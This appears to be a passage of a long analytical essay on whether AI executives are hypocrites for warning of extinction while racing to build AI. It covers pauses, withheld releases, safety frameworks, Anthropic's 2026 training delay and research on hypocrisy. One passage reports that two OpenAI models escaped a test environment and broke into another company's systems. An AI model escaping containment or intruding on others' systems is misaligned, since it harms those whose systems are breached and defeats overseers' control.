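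A more charitable reading of Musk is that if people are going to lose control of AI anyway, its values at that moment may decide how it treats them, and its builder has some influence over those values. He made a similar argument in 2023, saying that a very curious superintelligence would be less likely to wipe out humanity because it would find people interesting (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). The argument justifies xAI only if the company is better than its rivals at giving a model good values, and in July 2025 its chatbot was comparing itself to Hitler.

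## Whether any company paused or slowed down

Critics of the executives often say that no AI company ever paused. This is true in the strict sense that, between May 2023 and early December 2026, neither OpenAI, Google DeepMind nor Anthropic announced that it had stopped training more powerful models because of the danger. But the companies held back some products for safety reasons, and in November 2026 Anthropic postponed a training run. Headlines called some of these acts pauses, so whether any company paused depends partly on what the word means.

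### What counts as a pause

A company halts training if it stops making more capable models altogether, the step proposed in the pause letter. It delays a training run if it starts one run later than planned while the rest of its research continues. It withholds a release if it finishes a model but keeps it from the public, although its own staff may still use it. It can also promise to stop if some stated condition is met, which does not restrict its work until then.

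How much each step helps depends on the danger. Withholding a release does a lot to keep a model away from criminals, but much less to prevent a company from losing control of AI, because a model that stays inside the company can still help build its successor. People who fear extinction mostly worry about losing control, so they would gain most from a halt to training, the step companies have been least willing to take.

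### GPT-5 and the six months after the pause letter

In April 2023, about three weeks after the date of the pause letter, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". An early draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training it. At the Senate hearing in May, he said OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months. The letter's signers wanted a six-month pause, so OpenAI may have come close to doing what they asked while Altman was criticising them.

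In November 2023 Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. In May 2024 the company announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

It is hard to give Altman much credit for the gap, because a company with no fear of AI would probably have waited about as long. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and developers need time between generations to gather data and build a bigger computer. Altman also said at MIT that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. The letter's signers had wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody outside OpenAI could check what it was training.

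OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 is better evidence of caution. Altman told the senators that the company had waited more than six months after training the model before releasing it, and OpenAI spent part of that time testing it for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but did not release it until March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to make the first famous chatbot. Both delays came before the extinction statement, when the companies had fewer customers.

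### The record since the extinction statement

The table covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| Period | Main new models | Signs of growth | Delays and withheld releases | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2023 | PaLM 2, Claude 2, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 | The largest Gemini 1.0 model takes perhaps 2.5 times the computation of GPT-4 | Altman tells senators OpenAI has no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months | Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks |
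| 2024 | Gemini 1.5, Claude 3, GPT-4o, o1 | The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year | OpenAI withholds Voice Engine | Google DeepMind publishes a safety framework, and all three companies sign commitments in Seoul |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 | OpenAI has over nine times the computing capacity it had in 2023 | OpenAI postpones a downloadable model | All three companies revise their frameworks |
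| January–August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 | Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code | Anthropic delays Mythos. (By government order, Anthropic also withdraws two models and OpenAI restricts one) | Anthropic drops its promise to stop on its own |
| September–December 2026 | Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic has deals for $500 billion of computing | Anthropic delays a training run and holds back general releases | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI proposes limits on capability |

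The companies do not publish the size of their training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the largest Gemini 1.0 model about 5 × 10²⁵. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a company that halted for six months would miss one doubling.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from a later stage of training. A smaller run for that reason is a business decision, so it supports neither the critics nor the defenders. OpenAI's total computing capacity kept rising, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer.

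When AI companies voluntarily held back, they mostly did so by withholding or delaying releases. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which can imitate a voice from a 15-second recording, but kept it from the general public because it could be used for fraud. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose parameters anyone could download, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it less than a month later. These were sensible precautions, but neither product was among the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and OpenAI kept training its main models.

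Anthropic's delay of Mythos matters more, because Mythos was its most capable class of model. The first public model in that class was Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. Customers would have paid for it earlier. But Anthropic still used such models in its own research during the delay, and by June its Claude models were writing most of the company's new code.

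A company can announce a model before releasing it for reasons other than caution. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, but Carbon was not yet available to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, attributed this to Google's bad marketing.

### Withdrawals ordered by the government

The clearest interruption of the period was involuntary. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its abilities resembled those that had prompted the Anthropic order.

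On the seventh day of this "pause in the deployment of frontier AI capabilities", Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173* gave it slightly less than an even chance of ending by 1 July. The pause applied to customers' access to the models. Because the government required it, the episode doesn't show whether Amodei or Altman would have held back the same models by choice.

In making the race argument, companies often imply that even a short interruption would be ruinous while rivals keep going. Anthropic lost its two most advanced models for 19 days and held a record stock offering less than five months later. A halt to training would do more lasting damage than a halt to sales, but Anthropic could evidently withstand some interruption.

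### How safety frameworks turned a warning into a promise

The extinction statement contained no promise that a signer could break, but the safety frameworks that AI companies published later did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

All three work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability or comes close, the company must put matching safeguards in place before it goes further. These might be filters that block certain requests, or stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic originally committed to pausing training if the safeguards weren't ready, and OpenAI's first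 framework barred the company from continuing to develop a model whose risk it still rated "critical" after adding safeguards.

In May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and a dozen other companies made a promise to governments at a summit in Seoul. They committed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. This is the closest thing to a pledge to stop that the companies of Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Musk have all signed.

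The frameworks had some effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards. It did not have to pause, because it had already prepared those safeguards. But a company that writes its own framework can also loosen it. Eight days before the release, Anthropic revised its framework so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

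In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and remain more careful than the rival. The revision makes sense for a company in a race, but it means OpenAI's safeguards could fall to only slightly above those of its least careful competitor.

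### What Anthropic changed in 2026

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, went furthest. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of two articles by Mowshowitz with that title, reports that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that blindly following such a rule while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments but later argued inside the company for the change, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

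*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes a scenario that depends on an appendix to Anthropic's new policy, which still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone. Under the old policy, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Under the new one, a company two months ahead might have to delay for only two months. CA23, who expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it matters, would presumably expect a delay of a few weeks.

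Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports. In his second article, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company promises to make a good argument for each release but decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releases.

He is probably too harsh, because outsiders can criticize a published argument, and a company that cares about its reputation will not want to publish a foolish one. But he is right that no particular test result would now force Anthropic to stop.

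Whether the company broke a promise is harder to decide. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Mowshowitz points out in his second article that many people relied on the commitments when making important decisions. An engineer who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop would have reason to feel misled, even if the policy's terms allowed the change. The revision also weakens Amodei's defence against the hypocrisy charge. For more than two years he could answer "why don't you stop?" by pointing to the conditions under which Anthropic would, but since February 2026 those conditions have depended on what its competitors do.

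### The dispute over OpenAI's own condition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold, at which OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that the incident crossed that threshold.

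OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models, a research prototype that it said it had never meant to release, and restricted researchers' access to it. This went further than withholding a release, because OpenAI could no longer use the prototype in its research. But it fell well short of a pause in development, since the company went on to build and sell stronger models.

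No outsider can say whether OpenAI broke its promise to stop. The company reserves its "critical" cybersecurity tier for models that can attack well-defended targets largely on their own, and people can reasonably disagree about whether one incident proves that a model can do this. OpenAI wrote the condition, holds most of the evidence and decides whether a model has met it, so its promise is weak evidence of sincerity.

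### The statement and essays on pacing

On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development. Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatures. Of the three chief executives, she named only Amodei as a signer. OpenAI's best-known signer was Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's was Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment.

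The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but were worried about where the technology was heading. They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party confirming that everyone was doing so. The statement is therefore closer to the extinction statement than to the pause letter, although it does name something for governments to do.

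By September, pressure on the companies had grown. Coxon's resignation post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Within days, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman replied that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, according to Wheatley, but his only definite commitment was to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic was doing. Hassabis and Musk also endorsed the call within hours. Only Amodei and Altman made promises about their own companies, and neither promised to slow down.

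A joint slowdown would need help from Washington, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from doing that to raise prices. Amodei had asked for a waiver. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within two days of the essay's publication, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. His rejection gave the companies a good excuse for not making a joint agreement, but any of them could still slow down alone.

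The administration later softened its position a little. A White House accord that autumn recommended that the whole industry adopt measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic began working with its evaluators.

AI development did not visibly slow. Within about ten weeks of Amodei's essay, Google had announced two versions of Gemini 4, Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies must have done much of the training before September, so these releases do not show bad faith. Stronger evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between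 March 2024 and October 2025. A few days later, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI greatly speeding up its research.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. None of the three companies had announced a delayed training run before. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

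Anthropic also moved dozens of people from its core capabilities teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. They came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes these teams as dedicated to pushing the frontier. The moves may matter more than the delay, because a training run that starts six weeks late still happens, whereas an engineer who works on alignment for two years spends none of that time making models more powerful.

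Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect and block attempts at misuse. This had already delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) fairly describes the measure as a pause, though training had not stopped and customers could still use the models Anthropic was already selling.

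Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help develop more capable ones. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. He wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of even the shorter period. It is shorter because a long wait would hurt Anthropic more if its competitors did not have to wait, but its length also shows how much slowing down he will accept without a law.

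On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men, whose company was founded to build very powerful AI, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But the proposal depends on an agreement with competitors, so it did not require OpenAI to do anything that week.

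They suggested measuring ability by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward and can gain abilities without getting better at predicting text.

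These are serious objections to the measure, but two competitors were comparing these figures within a week of the proposal, and any enforceable limit would need that kind of exchange.

Google DeepMind made no comparable announcement that day. According to Constantin, the company had said on 29 November that AI's contribution to its own development had led to the latest leap in Gemini's abilities. Amodei wants the law to limit the speed of that process.

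### How much time the delay buys

The day after the essay, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress in which AI does a growing share of the research. The forecasters compare when AI reaches certain abilities with and without the delay. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so it produces a wide range of possible answers, and the median is the middle one.

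The estimate is only two or three days out of 42 because the forecasters assume that Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose a training run would have finished in March and now finishes in mid-April. In the extra weeks, researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the April model is better than the March one would have been, and the next generation loses very little. Rivals keep working too. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect, but even five times the estimate would be about two weeks.

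The same forecasters rate the 14-day wait more favorably. They expect that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. They estimate that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. They generously assume that this longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

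A company that waits 14 days before its researchers use a new model loses less than 14 days of progress, because they still have the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work done during the wait would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so each wait loses roughly 2.3 days. Six waits would lose about two weeks. The loss grows if each new model is much better at research than the last, which is also when a delay would be most useful.

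Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China, so they might be inclined to find half-measures inadequate. But they called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and the essay a step in the right direction, which suggests they did not simply choose low numbers. Their model may be wrong in either direction, since nobody has yet seen AI take over its own development from start to finish.

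*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's assessment that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by losing six weeks, but the world may still reach dangerous AI at almost the same time because a competitor keeps working.

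Amodei wanted the delay to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned, and did not present it mainly as a way to buy time for the world. If 100 extra people work on that for six weeks, they will do more than eleven years of labour in total, which could be valuable even if the delay postpones nothing. Outsiders will be able to judge that work only after the model exists.

### What Anthropic gave up

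In the November essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. As evidence, he linked to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was.

Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year. Several were signs of acceleration. The company had started a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Calvin also complained about the weaker safety policy and about a second framework, for complying with the law, that had no binding rules on models used only inside the company. The other three were about communication and lobbying, including Anthropic's comment after the White House accord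 that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei answered that the chips, computing and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He said the changes to the safety policy gave Anthropic the flexibility it needed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better.

The hypocrisy charge has always been that Anthropic warns of catastrophe while carrying on with ordinary business, so "ordinary business" is a weak reply to this critic. The company did make these decisions before September 2026, but Amodei had signed the extinction statement more than three years before that date.

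Amodei's own list of costly decisions is stronger. It includes the delay of Mythos, very strict filters against help with biological weapons, support for SB 53 and for export controls on chips, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China, which he has said cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. He also counts Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, its detailed public reports on risk, and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the November offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, reported in *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), that stock is worth $75 billion.

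Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions had substantial costs, although he thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them. Amodei himself pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. For example, export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a company whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would face lawsuits and worse. But a selfish motive for the whole list is harder to find, because a firm interested only in money would not normally quarrel with the military, refuse paying customers and give away 5% of its stock within about a year.

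By the standard of a costly signal, Anthropic's record is evidence that its leaders believe AI is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they were willing to slow down. Refusing to sell to Chinese companies, arguing with the Department of War and giving away stock did not make Claude less capable. The Mythos delay came closest to slowing frontier development of anything on Amodei's October list, but it applied to release, not training.

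On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, led a public statement against the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Hendrycks has advised Musk's xAI, so he is not entirely neutral about its rivals, but that can hardly explain the other signatures. Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. He may have planned it for months, since the run had been due to start that month, but the criticism gave him a reason to publicise it.

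Of the actions on record, only the delay held back the training of a frontier model for safety reasons, and it is the hardest to count as a sacrifice. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay.

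## Whether hypocrisy counts against the warning or only the person

Critics have a fairly good case for calling Musk a hypocrite over the pause letter, and a weaker one against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. But a hypocrite can still give an accurate warning. How much a finding of hypocrisy would show about the danger of AI depends on what "hypocrisy" means and why people believed the warning.

### Four meanings of hypocrisy

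Philosophers have not agreed on what hypocrisy is or what is wrong with it. In *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, Shea lists several faults that other philosophers have attributed to hypocrites, including deceit and a lack of seriousness about morality, and thinks all of these accounts face serious objections. Four meanings of "hypocrisy" matter for the charge against the AI executives.

The loosest definition of hypocrisy is inconsistency between what people say and what they do. Isserow and Klein think this "cannot be the whole story" because nearly everyone is sometimes inconsistent, as when they change their minds or their willpower fails.

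Weakness of will means failing to do what one sincerely thinks is right. Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, imagine Nina, who believes lying is wrong, feels awful every time she lies, and keeps lying. They don't consider her a hypocrite, though the people she lies to might.

*What's So Bad About Hypocrisy?*, published in First Things, treats pretence as essential to hypocrisy. Pretence means giving a false impression of one's beliefs or conduct, as when a politician fakes religious faith to win votes.

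Self-exemption means holding other people to a rule while excusing oneself. Fritz and Miller's example is Jeff, who cheats on the American law-school entrance exam and then reproaches Kate for doing the same.

These meanings give quite different verdicts on the two texts of 2023:

| Meaning | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on the extinction statement | Musk on the pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | None with the text, which asked nobody to stop | Slight, because his first model was weaker than those the letter covered |
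| Weakness of will | Little sign of it, since they defend building AI | Little sign of it, since he also defends building AI |
| Pretence | Possible, and hardest to rule out for Altman | Probably some, since he thought the request futile and did not mention his new company |
| Self-exemption | None, since the text sets no rule and blames nobody | None on paper, since the letter addressed every laboratory, but its limit would not have restricted his |

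The most sympathetic verdict would be weakness of will. An executive who said "I know I should stop, but I can't bring myself to" would be weak-willed like Nina. Sutskever and Brockman came close to saying this in their 2017 email about letting money drive their decisions. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Musk instead argue that a careful developer ought to build, so anyone who condemns them has to show that their argument is wrong.

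Self-exemption is also harder to prove than it seems. A laboratory that would stop if its rivals did, as in the two-laboratory game, wants a rule that would bind it too. Even Altman's reversal on licences was not self-exemption, because by 2025 he opposed them for every American developer.

Anthropic comes closer to a double standard, since it treats its rivals' race to the frontier as a danger and its own as part of the remedy. Whether that is hypocritical depends on whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute grades it only slightly ahead of OpenAI overall and level with it on existential safety. That is a rather small lead to justify judging its own race differently.

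### The standing to blame

Fritz and Miller count a person as a hypocrite about a rule if they are to blame for breaking it and are disposed to blame others, but not themselves, for breaking it, without a good reason for the difference. They focus on dispositions because people can forget what they did. If Jeff cheated twenty years ago and has forgotten it, but would feel guilty if he remembered, he can blame Kate for cheating without being a hypocrite.

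Many philosophers think a hypocrite loses the standing to blame, meaning the right to criticise others for the same fault. As Fritz and Miller explain, R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that everyone has an interest in protection from moral criticism. In his view, a hypocrite exposes other people to criticism while shielding himself, so he treats their interests as less important than his own, which violates the moral equality of persons.

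Fritz and Miller agree with Wallace that equality is what matters, but think Wallace's explanation does not cover private blame, which its target may never notice. They argue that people have a right to blame one another because they are moral equals. A hypocrite's double standard implicitly rejects that equality, and someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right. They compare the hypocrite to a son who disowns his parents and comes back years later to demand his inheritance.

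Macalester Bell disputes all this. In a 2013 essay that Fritz and Miller quote, Bell points out that people who blame others in petty, mean or arrogant ways don't seem to lose the right to blame, so it is unclear why hypocrites should. Bell adds that people can learn from a corrupt critic as well as from a pure one.

Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant person, unlike a hypocrite, may judge himself by the same rules as everybody else. This is a good reply to the comparison. They also say that Bell confuses the usefulness of blame with the right to blame. They may be right, but a government deciding whether to regulate AI has much more reason to care about usefulness, because it wants to know whether the critic has noticed a real problem.

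In a later article, Fritz and Miller (2021) say it is largely uncontroversial that hypocrites lose standing, but that the reason is disputed. The main rival to the equality view is that hypocrites lose standing because they don't take the rule seriously enough. That view fits the complaint against the AI companies somewhat better, because a company can neglect a danger it calls a global priority without blaming anyone else for neglecting it.

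The extinction statement blames nobody, so its signers did not need standing to blame. The pause letter came closer to blame, since it criticised laboratories for racing to build systems that nobody could reliably control. Musk's testimony that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit is a much clearer case of blame. On Fritz and Miller's account, he has lost the right to blame Altman for running a for-profit AI company if he does not also blame himself for owning one.

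He could still be right that the pursuit of profit makes AI dangerous. Kate cheated no matter who points it out, and Fritz and Miller say explicitly that a person can lack the standing to blame someone who deserves blame.

### "You do it too"

Logicians call the reply "you do it too" *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Using it to show that a claim is false is a fallacy. Whether people could keep control of a superintelligence depends on how the system works and what safeguards they have, so proof that Altman was a hypocrite would not make it any easier to control.

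The hypocrisy charge is more relevant when a claim rests on somebody's word. If a researcher publishes an experiment in which a model deceives its users, others can repeat it and ignore the researcher's character. The extinction statement is a single sentence followed by a list of names, with no experiment or argument to check, and it persuades people mainly because of who signed it. A reader who cannot judge the risk may therefore reasonably ask how the signers behave.

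Behaviour can be strong evidence of what an expert believes. Suppose an engineer says a bridge is about to collapse, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer means it. The listener then learns that the engineer drives across the bridge every day. If 10% of engineers who feared a collapse would do that, compared with 90% of those who did not fear one, the chance that the engineer means it falls to 10%.

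Continuing to build AI after warning of extinction is weaker evidence of disbelief than crossing a bridge after warning that it will collapse. An engineer can avoid the collapse by staying off the bridge, but an executive who closes his company is still exposed to everyone else's AI. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that an executive means his warning. Suppose also that 70% of executives who seriously fear extinction would keep building, because of the race argument, the money or both, as would all of those who don't fear it. Learning that he keeps building then lowers the chance that he means the warning to about 41%.

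Climate researchers are in a similar position, since giving up flying would hardly change the climate they live in. According to Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests*, professors of climate change flew more than any other group in data from 2017. Their flying doesn't show that they believe global warming is harmless. The study found that family commitments and the availability of low-carbon options were better predictors of how much scientists flew.

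Skipping an easy precaution is better evidence that an executive does not believe his own warning than skipping a drastic one. An executive who fears extinction may have a reason not to close his company. He has much less reason to release a powerful model without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025, because publishing a report takes little effort and does not let a rival get ahead.

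The executives' behaviour can also give listeners more reason to worry about AI than the warning alone. If people who sincerely fear extinction keep building because of competition and money, less frightened people are unlikely to stop.

### Signers with no AI company

The warning rests on more than the executives' word. Of the first 50 signatories on the Center for AI Safety's list, 20 gave a job at a company that develops AI. Most of the other 30 were academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts and Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007.

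A reader who distrusts the industry can cross out all 20 industry signatories and still have a list that would have made news. The remaining 30 are not fully independent of the industry either. Hinton had just left Google, Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, and Anca Dragan, who signed as a Berkeley professor, was running AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind by 2026. Academics can also gain attention and research money from a frightening problem, although far less than a founder can gain from a successful AI company.

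Many of the signers had read the same arguments, so thirty names are not thirty separate pieces of evidence. If those arguments are bad, the number of people who accepted them adds little support to the warning. Some signers also had no special knowledge of AI. Bill McKibben is known for writing about the environment and Laurence Tribe for constitutional law. The signatures of researchers such as Russell and Barto are stronger evidence, because those researchers could examine the arguments for themselves.

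### Why people dislike hypocrites

Most people do not work through all this when they hear a warning. Psychologists have studied how they react instead.

Jillian Jordan and three colleagues ran five studies for *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). They suspected that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal, because someone who condemns a fault seems to promise that they do not have it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, the 619 participants in the first study, which was online, read about possible wrongdoing such as doping on a track team or cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they did not know how that character actually behaved.

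In the second study, condemning a fault did more for a character's reputation than saying "I don't do that". The third compared characters who all committed the same fault, such as downloading music illegally. Some had condemned it, some had denied doing it and some had said nothing. Participants rated the hypocrites lowest for qualities such as trustworthiness and likeability, with an average of 32 points, but the liars scored only slightly higher, at 36. The silent characters averaged 45.

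The fourth study is the most relevant to the executives. Jordan and her colleagues added "honest hypocrites", who condemned a fault but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who committed the same fault and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, admitting to a different but equally serious fault did not help, so confession helped only when it corrected the false impression that the condemnation had given.

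This theory explains well why people were annoyed that Musk signed the pause letter without mentioning his new company. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, by contrast, listed their company positions beside their names on the extinction statement, so nobody could mistake them for outsiders.

But openness does not always help. In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) ran six studies with 3,545 participants, comparing people who said "It is never okay to lie" and then lied with people who said "It is sometimes okay to lie" and told equivalent lies. The second group were consistent, and most participants privately shared their view. Participants still tended to judge them more harshly than the hypocrites, because they took the absolute statement as a better sign of future honesty.

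The two findings are compatible, because Jordan's honest hypocrites admitted doing something they called wrong, while the flexible speakers in the later studies said it was sometimes acceptable. Amodei is closer to the flexible speakers, since he admits "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy but thinks building AI is justified. Anthropic also moved from an absolute promise to a flexible one in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own. If people judge AI companies as they judge liars, that change may have lost Anthropic more trust than leaving in place a promise it expected to break. This is speculative, because Huppert and her colleagues studied honesty, not dangerous technology.

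### Climate researchers and their energy bills

The closest well-studied parallel to an AI executive who warns about AI is a climate researcher who uses a lot of energy. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published the first research on it in 2016. Attari said in the Inside Climate News article *Climate Scientists' Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* that earlier studies had examined overweight doctors who give diet advice, but none had examined climate scientists.

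Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes two online surveys with about 3,000 participants. Each participant read one of 18 short stories about a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. The stories differed in how much energy the researcher used. Participants found heavy users much less credible and were less inclined to follow their advice. They minded a wasteful home more than frequent flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's emissions (Attari, *No One's Perfect*, Behavioral Scientist), so they were not judging hypocrisy by the harm it did.

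The follow-up is more relevant to the AI case because it tested support for government policy as well as personal habits. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, recruited 3,646 Americans online. Each read about a leading climate researcher who gave a talk and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked about his home, he described it as either modest, with efficient appliances and green electricity, or large, with a high energy bill.

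On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 when his home was modest and 0.07 when it was large. This gap may be slightly inflated because one of the six questions used to calculate the score asked whether his behaviour was consistent with his advice. Participants could answer that from the story without thinking any less of his expertise, and that question alone could in principle change the score by up to a third of a point.

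The effect on support for policies was much smaller, evidently because people had their own views on them. Support for five of the six policies was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher had the large home. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of the other differences are larger. Of the participants who found the researcher least credible, 4 out of 34 supported a carbon tax, compared with 69 out of 81 of those who found him most credible. But people who already wanted a carbon tax probably also thought better of a man who recommended one. The random assignment of stories supports only the smaller effect.

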